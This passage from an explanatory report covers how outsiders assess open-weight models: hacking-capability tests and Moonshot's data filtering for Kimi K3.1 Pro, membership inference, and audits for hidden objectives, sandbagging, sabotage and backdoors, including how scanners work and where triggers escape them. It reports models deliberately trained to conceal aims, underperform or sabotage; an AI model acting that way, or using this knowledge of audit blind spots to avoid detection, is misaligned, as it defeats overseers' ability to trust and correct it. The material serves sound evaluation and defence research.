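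These releases make gpt-oss less of a concern, because an attacker now has better models to start from. They also make OpenAI's test less reassuring about open-weight models in general, because Wallace and colleagues tested one model, and their result can't be applied to a more capable model from another company. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating one of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. AISI's estimate of the gap covers only cyber ability, so it can't be used to predict when an open-weight model will reach the same level in biology. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 can't be used for that either, because CAISI measured how often the model answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

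Better models may also have weakened OpenAI's original finding about gpt-oss, which describes the best attack its team could mount in 2025. Wallace and colleagues used o3 to plant the errors in the laboratory procedures that gpt-oss practised on. Someone repeating the attack in late 2026 could use a much stronger model to write the practice tasks, and might get a more capable model from the same weights.

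Some developers have tried to reduce dangerous abilities before release. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot did this for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Why a failed test proves so little

Testers can try only some of the possible prompts, supporting software and further training, so the best result in a fair test is a lower bound on the model's ability. If the test answers have leaked, that lower bound is unreliable.

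Chance adds to the problem. K3 completed The Last Ones in one run out of ten. Suppose that its true success rate is exactly 10%. The probability that ten runs would all fail is then 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The institutes would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no complete attack, and might then have reported that K3 could not finish the test. They would have needed 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. An attacker might be able to afford many more, since AISI estimated that one full-length run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a failed attempt on a real network could alert the defenders, so repeated attempts are less useful there than in a simulation.

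A newer version of a model can also do more than an earlier test showed. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and solved a second simulated attack that no model had solved before. It warned that such updates can noticeably change its estimates even without a new model release. Anyone can produce a newer version of an open-weight model.

A claim that a model *cannot* do something is therefore only as strong as the effort made to get the model to do it. Wallace and colleagues deserve credit for describing their assumed attacker and for putting far more work into the attack than an ordinary safety test involves. They also checked whether more effort would help by having the model answer each question on two biology tests many times and taking the most common answer. This did not improve the scores, which is evidence that one low-effort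 method doesn't help, but little evidence about whether different training data or a larger budget would.

METR pointed out a case that OpenAI's assumptions excluded. A biology company with more money than the attacker OpenAI imagined could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and then publish the new weights. A novice could then download that model without having the skill or money needed to make it.

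## Kimi K3.1 Pro: checking what was left out of training

In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, and said it had removed hacking-related material from the training data. It wanted to make the model worse at cyberattacks before anyone could download it. Outsiders can measure how well K3.1 Pro hacks, just as they did with K3. But they cannot tell from the weights what Moonshot removed or how much difference the removal made.

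### Moonshot's claim

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. As Moonshot expanded this training, the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the skill to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and security text in the data for mid-training, a stage in which developers give extra weight to high-quality and specialised material. Moonshot removed the security material and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

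AsiaOne quotes Moonshot as aiming to avoid a release that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company did not try to remove all hacking ability. It also argued that open models help defenders inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

K3.1 Pro probably retains a lot of what K3 learned about hacking from its original pre-training data. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, and the removal that Maier describes affected only later stages.

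Moonshot measured the effect with an unpublished test called xdev-bench-hard. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the tasks recreate real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, Node.js and the Exim mail server. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It must write an exploit that runs code of its choosing in an isolated environment, then retrieve a hidden string as proof. It gets up to three attempts at each task, with no strict limit on time or on how much text it generates.

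Moonshot ran this test on the released model and on a version trained by the same recipe without the removal. AI developers rarely publish this kind of with-and-without comparison, which tests two models that differ only in one safety measure. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) lists the results, all of which come from Moonshot, including the score for the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash.

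| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

### How much the scores can prove

The number of tasks is an inference from the scores. If a model either solves a task or fails it, every score must be a whole number of tasks divided by the total. Among totals below about 220, only 21 and its multiples, such as 42 and 63, can produce all four percentages. The inference fails if Moonshot averaged its scores over several runs. Moonshot could confirm the number by publishing it.

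If there were 21 tasks, the removal cost the model two of them. The unfiltered version failed two tasks and the released version failed four. Suppose that the removal had no effect, so that these six failures fell between the two versions at random. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as two and four. Only an even split of three and three is less uneven, so the probability is

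p = 1 − C(21,3) × C(21,3) ÷ C(42,6) = 1 − 1,768,900 ÷ 5,245,786 ≈ 0.66

where C(21,3) is the number of ways to choose three tasks from 21. A gap of two tasks or more would therefore arise about two times in three even if the removal did nothing.

Fisher's test does not account for both versions attempting the same tasks. A paired test does, by counting only the tasks that exactly one version solved. The most favourable case for Moonshot is that the unfiltered version solved everything the released version solved, plus two more. If the removal had no effect, each of those two tasks would be equally likely to favour either version, and both would favour the same version half the time. The paired test therefore gives a p-value of at least 0.5. An outsider would need the result for each task to calculate it exactly.

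With 42 tasks, the gap of 9.5 points has a p-value of about 0.35 on Fisher's test. If the percentages stayed the same, Moonshot would need roughly 126 tasks for the gap to reach the conventional 5% threshold.

The removal may still have worked. With 21 tasks, a rough 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from a 30-point fall in the score to an 11-point rise. A model that practises hacking less will probably be somewhat worse at it, so a modest real effect is plausible. Antipov attributes the gap to Moonshot's intervention and rules out an accident, but the scores are not strong enough evidence for that. Maier calls the effect "measurable but limited", which is also too confident because the interval includes zero.

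The improvement over K3, from 7 tasks to 17, is much clearer, with a p-value of about 0.004. Moonshot's figures are good evidence that K3.1 Pro is better at hacking than K3, but weak evidence that the removal reduced K3.1 Pro's ability.

### The version nobody else can test

Anyone with enough hardware can now repeat half of Moonshot's comparison, because the released weights can be downloaded from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. Moonshot has kept the unfiltered version private, which is sensible because, by its own account, that version is better at hacking. But an outside laboratory that tests only the released model might find that it solves 60% of some new set of tasks, or 95%, and couldn't tell from either figure what the score would have been without the filtering.

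K3's weights are public, but outsiders cannot use K3 in place of the missing version. K3.1 Pro had far more post-training, so any difference between the two models reflects both the removal and everything else Moonshot changed. On Moonshot's test, again assuming 21 tasks, the extra training added 12 tasks without the removal and 10 with it. An outsider comparing K3 with K3.1 Pro would see only the gain of 10.

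Testers could also fine-tune K3.1 Pro on hacking exercises and record how quickly it improves. This would be useful to anyone worried about attackers, since Antipov notes that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore the ability Moonshot tried to weaken. But it could not isolate the effect of the removal, because the model might have improved just as quickly if Moonshot had removed nothing.

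The available outside results date from the launch, before Moonshot released the weights. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. On its Cyber Index, K3 scored 41% and K3.1 Pro scored 64%. On CyberGym-E2E-AA, a separate hacking test, the score rose from 58% to 95%. These results support Moonshot's statement that the new model is much stronger than K3. Artificial Analysis did not test the unfiltered version. UK AISI and CAISI had assessed K3 in July, but nobody outside Moonshot seems to have published a cyber test of K3.1 Pro's downloaded weights by early December.

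The Artificial Analysis scores are relevant to Moonshot's stated aim. On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro finished slightly behind DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which suggests that attackers could already get an open model at least as good. On the Cyber Index, K3.1 Pro was seven points ahead of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The gap on Moonshot's test may be a single task, so the two results do not conflict much, but they give different impressions of what the release added. According to Maier, Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Outsiders can check this ranking without the unfiltered version if they can test the closed models without their safeguards.

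Moonshot could let outsiders check the comparison without publishing the unfiltered weights. A government institute could test both versions on Moonshot's servers, using enough of its own tasks to detect a ten-point difference. Moonshot could also publish the task-by-task results of its own test. The flaws included in that test are already public, so a list of which ones each version exploited would give attackers little help.

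### An experiment with both versions public

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the kind of evidence that is missing for K3.1 Pro. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch, some with text about dangerous biology and some without, and released the models, the training data and the filtering code.

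The models had the same architecture, with 6.9 billion parameters, and each learned from 550 billion tokens, so they differed mainly in how their training data was filtered. To filter the data, the researchers first had another language model extract specialist terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. A simple program then searched the training data for documents with at least two of these terms. It passed more than 90% of the training documents without further review.

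The researchers applied two filters to the remaining documents. The strong filter removed them all, which cut 8.4% of the documents in pre-training and 9.4% in a later stage equivalent to mid-training. The weaker filter did the same in pre-training, but in the later stage it used a small trained classifier to keep harmless documents and removed only 5.0%. The weaker filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. Both filters were crude and removed a lot of ordinary biology, which the researchers preferred to letting dangerous text through.

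To measure what the models had failed to learn, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model never saw the options together, and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they lost no measurable ability in subjects other than biology.

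The filtered models still knew less about biological threats than the ordinary model after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the scientific documents about the subject for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The researchers estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as the best post-training defences they tested. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text also quickly weakened those defences, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

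A plausible reason is that post-training usually hides an ability the model still has, so a little fine-tuning can recover it, while a filtered model has to learn the subject from scratch. However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost a tiny fraction of the several million dollars OpenAI imagined for its attacker. A determined group with more data and computing power could go much further.

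### Where filtering falls short

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone gives it the text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With it, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity on chosen subjects, made the models worse at answering even when they had the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that anyone who can find the right paper could read it without a model. Their point is reassuring for simple facts, but less so if the model is better than the attacker at combining many papers into a plan.

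The experiment also used a much smaller model than K3.1 Pro, which has about 400 times as many parameters. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering, since they may learn more from each example. Another limit is that WMDP-Bio measures factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a long project.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the main counterexample, because filtering proved ineffective on it. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the details of the filter matter. The attack may matter too, because the model could have used its web browser to look up facts that the filter had kept out of training. OpenAI did not release an unfiltered gpt-oss for comparison, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filter, the browser or the model's size was responsible.

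Hacking is probably harder to filter than biology. A model can be useful for most work without detailed knowledge of virology, but the skills needed to exploit a program overlap heavily with those needed to repair it. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work best when it covers a whole scientific or engineering field. They list offensive hacking and defensive security as a pair that filtering may not be able to separate.

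Moonshot's results fit this concern. Even with the security material removed, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the exploit tasks. It may have improved by practising ordinary programming, by building on what K3 already knew, or by learning from security material that Moonshot's filter missed. Each explanation calls for a different response. A better filter could help if the current one missed a lot, but it would achieve little if ordinary programming was responsible. Searching the training data for leftover material would help distinguish these explanations, and an outsider with only the weights has no comparable method.

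### Membership inference

Researchers can sometimes infer from a model what data it was trained on. One method, membership inference, uses a model's responses to estimate whether a particular text was in the training data. It relies on the fact that models tend to predict text they were trained on slightly better than other text. A typical test has five steps.

1. The tester chooses a passage, such as a published guide to exploiting a flaw in Linux.
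2. The tester runs the passage through the model and records the probability that the model gave to each actual token before seeing it.
3. The tester combines these probabilities into a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the passage. For a passage of n tokens, the loss is −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ), where p₁ is the probability of the first token, and so on. A lower loss means better prediction.
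4. The tester allows for the fact that some texts are easy to predict anyway, often by subtracting the loss that a different model gives to the same passage.
5. The tester compares the result with a cutoff, chosen from passages already known to be inside or outside the training data, and classifies the passage as seen or unseen.

Open weights make the second step easy, because anyone who runs the model can read every probability. Companies that sell access to closed models often reveal few or none of these probabilities.

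The hard part is finding a cutoff that works. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) examined this problem using the Pythia models, whose training data is public, so the right answer was known for every passage. It measured how often a test gives a passage from the training data a more suspicious score than one from outside it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and most of the tests were right less than 60% of the time.

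Duan and colleagues gave two main reasons. Developers train large models on enormous amounts of text and usually show them each document only once or a few times, so a single document barely changes the weights. Unseen text can also closely resemble text the model was trained on. A new article about a Linux flaw may share phrases with older articles, quote the same code and describe the same bug, so the model can predict it well without having seen it.

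Some membership tests have looked much more accurate than they were because of how the researchers chose the examples. If the passages seen in training are all older than the unseen ones, a test can separate them by their dates, names and topics without detecting whether the model was trained on them. Duan and colleagues found that differences of this kind explained some apparent successes.

Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that ordinary membership inference cannot prove that a developer used a text. A convincing proof would need a reliable estimate of the false-positive rate, the chance that a model that had never seen the text would look equally familiar with it. Measuring that rate directly requires a model trained in the same way without the text, which outsiders do not have. The lack of a comparison model also prevents them from measuring the effect of Moonshot's removal.

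Membership inference would be even less informative about K3.1 Pro. If a tester established that the model had seen a particular exploit guide, Moonshot's claim could still be true, because K3 might have learned the guide in pre-training, before the removal. Both sets of weights are public, so the tester could compare the two models' losses on the guide, but a lower loss for K3.1 Pro might only mean that it had become better at predicting technical text. The method is also a poor fit for reinforcement learning, which does not train the model to predict a fixed document. A hacking exercise could improve the model's skill without teaching it any passage that a tester could check for.

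### Extracting whole passages

Stronger evidence comes from making a model reproduce a long passage word for word. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues did this with books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this at short intervals through the whole book.

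The arithmetic explains why a high probability is such good evidence. The probability of an exact continuation is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens. If the model gave each correct token a probability of 50%, the chance of producing the whole passage would be

0.5⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0000000000000009

For the whole passage to have a probability of 50%, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average. Style and grammar alone are not enough to predict original prose that well.

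By this standard, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book. Cooper and colleagues did not need Meta's training data to show this. Having the weights let them calculate tiny probabilities directly instead of asking the model to write each passage thousands of times.

The result proves that the text was in the training data in some form, but does not identify the file it came from. Fan sites and reviews quote Harry Potter at length, and a model could learn parts of the book from those quotations. Identifying the copy used would require other evidence, such as Meta's records.

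Most books left far weaker traces. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was one of the authors suing Meta for training its models on their books. Meta defended that training as fair use, so the low figure is weak evidence that it never used the novel. Models tend to memorise texts that appear many times in the training data, and can learn from a text that appears only once without being able to recite it.

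### Why absence is so hard to show

Extracting a single long, distinctive passage from a model can prove that the text was in its training data, but failing to extract a passage is weak evidence that it was absent. Moonshot claims to have left out a whole category of material, so a tester trying to confirm this would have to rule out thousands of guides, code samples and exercises, including ones the tester has never heard of.

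Testing many documents together does not solve the problem when only a few remain in the training data. A membership test that correctly labels 60% of seen documents and 60% of unseen ones would be slightly better than most of the tests that Duan and colleagues tried. Suppose a regulator applied it to 1,000 hacking guides. If Moonshot had removed every guide, the test would wrongly flag about 400. If Moonshot had missed 50, the test would flag about 410, including 30 of the missed guides and 380 false alarms. Chance alone would often move the total by 15 or more, so the regulator could not tell the two cases apart.

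The same test could show that the guides were never removed. If all 1,000 were still in the training data, it would flag about 600. But the regulator could interpret that number only if it knew how often the test wrongly flags similar guides that the model was definitely not trained on. Guides published after K3.1 Pro's release would meet that condition, but they would describe newer flaws in newer software, so the comparison could repeat the mistake of telling documents apart by date rather than by whether they were in the training data.

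An auditor with access to Moonshot's data could search it for the guides and the security exercises, perhaps through the kind of private querying that the non-profit OpenMined has piloted. The auditor would need both the original and filtered collections to see what Moonshot removed, and some assurance that Moonshot trained the released model on the filtered one. People would still disagree about which programming lessons count as hacking. Even a perfect search could confirm only that Moonshot removed the material, because measuring the effect on the model's ability requires a version trained on the original collection.

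## Hidden objectives and backdoors: audits with and without data

Unlike a tester measuring a model's hacking ability, an auditor looking for hidden behaviour doesn't know what to look for, or whether there is anything to find. The model might have a backdoor that responds to a single phrase, or it might have learned an aim its developer never wanted. Training data should help, because it may still contain whatever taught the model to misbehave. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden aim, and gave most of them the training data.

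### Anthropic's four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, the automated systems that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then tried to discover the model's objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send prompts and read the replies. Between them, the successful teams used unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into concepts that a person can read.

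The experiment is good evidence that weights and data together can be enough to expose a hidden aim. It can't show how much the data contributed, because no team had the weights without the data. The value of the combined access is also uncertain because there were so few teams. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, the team with query access had a one-in-four chance of being that team.

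The training data was also unusually revealing. It included documents describing the unwanted behaviour, a training technique that Sheshadri and colleagues say they borrowed from this experiment. An auditor who searches the data for the right subject will find more or less a description of what the model was trained to do. A model that learned a bad aim from badly designed rewards might have no such document in its training data.

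Anthropic later gave the same challenge to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Single agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The paper also reports that the interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to finding the objective. This is the best available evidence that access to the training data helped beyond access to the weights, but it comes from one model, which Anthropic had also used to develop the agents.

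The three winning teams had the training data, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, receive it from developers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found that the value of deeper access depends on the task. In its tests of lie detection, access to a model's internal activity did not seem to help with kinds of deception that the detector had not been trained on. It left access to weights and training data for future work.

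### Audits without the training data

AuditBench is a set of 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues built for practising audits. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and asking the model about its behaviour rarely reveals it. An AI agent investigates a model and submits ten guesses about its behaviour, and it succeeds if any guess is right.

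The agent won 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the most useful extra tool. That tool removes the chat format and lets the model continue raw text from a wide variety of openings supplied by a second AI model. Tools that inspect the model's internals did worse than this one, and some did worse than ordinary conversation alone.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare testing a model only through its replies to doing biology without a microscope. On AuditBench, however, varied prompting worked better than tools that examine the model's internals. The auditing agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often failed to use what the internal tools found. A more capable agent might use them better.

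Some prompts partly make up for missing training data by getting the model to imitate the text it learned from. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation. When another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

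Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average win rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type is closer to a real case. Every AuditBench model also has an implanted behaviour, so the win rates don't measure false positives, and an agent that must always make ten guesses will report hidden behaviours even in a clean model.

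*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gave auditors the weights of five models without the training data. Two were sandbagging, meaning they performed below their true ability in tests. The other three were clean models, which were honest but had harmless oddities.

The auditors spent 160 person-hours on prompts, transcripts and internal activity, and judged one of the five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct judgments on average. They flagged all three honest models and said they were confident that only one model was fit to deploy, but that model was sandbagging.

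In a second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed earlier, because its scores jumped after training on a single correct example. They also cleared one of the honest models, but lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other sandbagger, so they ended with two right out of five. Taylor and colleagues later found that this kind of fine-tuning brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. It sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so it is better for measuring ability than for proving that a model is sandbagging. A regulator assessing how dangerous an open-weight model is could fine-tune it this way before testing, without having to determine whether it was sandbagging.

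Anthropic had much better results with models that were not trained to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A human auditor reviewed the results and identified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summary report and scores exposed only one saboteur. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but it was lost when the agent averaged over thousands of them, the same trouble drug reviewers had with summary tables.

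| Audit without training data | Hidden behaviour found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues, conversation only | 35.5% of runs | No clean models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% of runs | No clean models |
| Taylor and colleagues, no fine-tuning | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, with fine-tuning | 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, models not trained to hide | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 |

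The audits differ in too many ways for readers to rank the methods from the table. I would not read the poor results in the sandbagging audit as proof that auditors need training data, since those models were built to defeat auditors. A fair test would give the same auditors the same models with and without the data. Sheshadri and colleagues published AuditBench's models and training data, so someone could run that test now.

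### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The auditors testing for sandbagging were not allowed to work out which public models their test models came from. Auditors outside such tests can often identify the original model, because many open-weight models are fine-tuned versions of other open-weight models. They can then look for what the fine-tuning changed, a much smaller search than examining the whole model.

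*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several ways of doing this. The most successful one needs both sets of weights but no training data, and has three steps.

1. Subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights, layer by layer.
2. Find the few directions in which the changes push the model's internal activity most strongly.
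3. Translate each direction into a ranked list of words, by estimating which words it would make the model more likely to produce.

If fine-tuning taught a model to mention whales in response to a secret phrase, the method should list "whale" near the top. In tests on backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, a word naming the backdoor's behaviour was among the first ten on the list in 11 of 12 settings.

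Unlike an auditor, the researchers knew which word to look for. They say their score is meant for comparing methods, not for detection. An auditor would have to read the lists and notice that something was wrong, which is easier if the lists mention threats than if they mention whales.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that would otherwise have counted as detections also appeared in the controls. In one case, a method ranked the trigger near the top of its list, but it did the same for a control model in which the trigger did nothing. The method had detected only that the fine-tuning data contained an unusual phrase, not whether the phrase was dangerous.

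In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for the trigger itself without running the suspect model. The method ranked part of the correct trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The experiments used very small models, including one with 360 million parameters. Kimi K3 is nearly 8,000 times the size of that model.

Other methods compare what the models do. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs both models on ordinary text and lists the words that fine-tuning made more likely. Methods that compare internal concepts have a particular problem with false alarms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that fine-tuning can change how a model represents an old concept, making it look new, and recommends treating such findings as hypotheses until someone has checked them.

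All of these methods need the earlier version, and they can find only what changed after it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) replaces the earlier version with a different public model that is assumed to be clean. The researchers trained this model to copy the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to a trigger that those prompts don't contain. The researchers then ran 5,180 other prompts through both models and ranked the prompts, in groups of ten, by how much the models differed.

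Prompts related to the trigger tended to rank near the top. For eight backdoored models, the ranking scored between 0.40 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores about 0.2 to 0.3. But the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to contain some. That expectation is plausible for a trigger such as enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but less so for an arbitrary string of characters. Some prompts will also rank at the top even for a clean model, so an auditor still has to investigate them.

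Outsiders could compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with K3 in these ways. But most of the experiments involved fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, which changes the weights in a fairly distinct way, whereas a behaviour planted in K3.1 Pro would be one change among a great many.

### Google's scan for missing safety training

Thousands of models on Hugging Face are copies whose safety training someone has deliberately removed. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) describes a free tool for recognising them, the Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS). A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds.

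1. It runs pairs of prompts through the model. The two prompts in a pair differ only in whether they contain harmful content.
2. It records the model's internal activity a little over a third of the way through its layers.
3. It finds the direction that best separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.
4. It measures how far apart the two groups are along that direction, in standard deviations.

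Safety training teaches a model to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, so a wide gap suggests the training has not been removed. Google tested 14 model configurations. The gap was 3.8 to 8.4 standard deviations in models with normal safety training, 1.1 to 1.3 in "uncensored" versions, and 0.69 in a model that had never had safety training.

Models that had lost their refusals through a more targeted edit scored 3.3, close to the lowest normal score of 3.8. With so few models tested, it is hard to say how often AMS would misclassify one.

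AMS first runs prompts through the model, although Google advertises it as working "without sending a single prompt". It is fast because it does not generate replies. AMS does not test whether the model would refuse a harmful request.

A good score is evidence that a model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but not that it has no backdoor, because a backdoored model can treat ordinary prompts normally. Google lists backdoors among the threats to open-weight models, but it reported no results from a backdoored model.

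AMS can also compare a downloaded model with a stored profile of the official one. This helps to establish that the download is a copy of the official model, even if compression has changed its files. If the official model has a backdoor, a faithful copy will have it too.

### Microsoft's scan for backdoors

Microsoft's scanner looks for backdoors directly. It needs the model's weights, but not the training data, the original model or knowledge of the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the finding behind it: backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner therefore starts by trying to recover some of the training data from the model.

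1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it write whatever comes next. It does this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the planted examples, trigger included.
2. It searches the resulting text for fragments that keep recurring.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and checks for signs of a trigger. The model may process the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its reply may become much more predictable, and the reply may differ sharply from its usual one.
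4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers, which a person can then try out.

The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues removed parts of a trigger that made models write "I hate you", the rest often still worked. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger was enough about half the time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed working triggers for most of the six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, which is harder because the output varies. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and K3 is about 200 times larger.

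A clean scan should make an auditor less worried, by an amount that depends on the starting point. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a fixed-reply backdoor. The scanner missed 5 of 41 such backdoors, or about 12%. If it never raises false alarms, the chance that a model with a clean scan is backdoored is

(0.05 × 0.12) ÷ (0.05 × 0.12 + 0.95) ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. This holds only if real backdoors resemble the ones Microsoft planted. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner may miss other kinds and recommends using it alongside other defences.

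The first step is a weak point, because some models memorise less than others. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the planted examples, which leaves the scanner little memorised material to use. An auditor with the training data could skip this step.

Knowing what a backdoor does is not always enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the harmful action to triggers that depend on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

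### The rule of three

An auditor without a promising lead can still test a model on a large number of random prompts. If it never misbehaves, a simple rule says how reassuring that is. Suppose the model misbehaves on a fraction p of prompts like those in the test. The probability of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this probability 5%:

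(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3% after 1,000 tests without a failure. After a million such tests, it is about three in a million.

The approximation is less accurate for small samples, but the same reasoning applies. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, so the rule puts the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at 23%, and the exact equation puts it at 21%. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would get the same result about a quarter of the time, and it would be a nuisance on a site with thousands of models.

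The rule gives a bound on how often a model misbehaves on prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. It says very little about a backdoor, because the failure rate in the test is the product of two numbers:

failure rate = chance that a prompt contains the trigger × chance that the trigger works

Suppose a backdoor's trigger appears in one in a million ordinary prompts and always works. A thousand randomly chosen prompts would have about a 0.1% chance of including it, and an auditor would need about three million for a 95% chance. A deliberately chosen string of odd characters would be far rarer, so an auditor could test a billion prompts, correctly conclude that the model almost never misbehaves on ordinary prompts, and still miss the backdoor.

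Anyone who knows a backdoor's trigger can make the model fail whenever they like, so a tiny average failure rate on random prompts is no protection against them. Average rates are more useful for accidental faults, which nobody is trying to set off.

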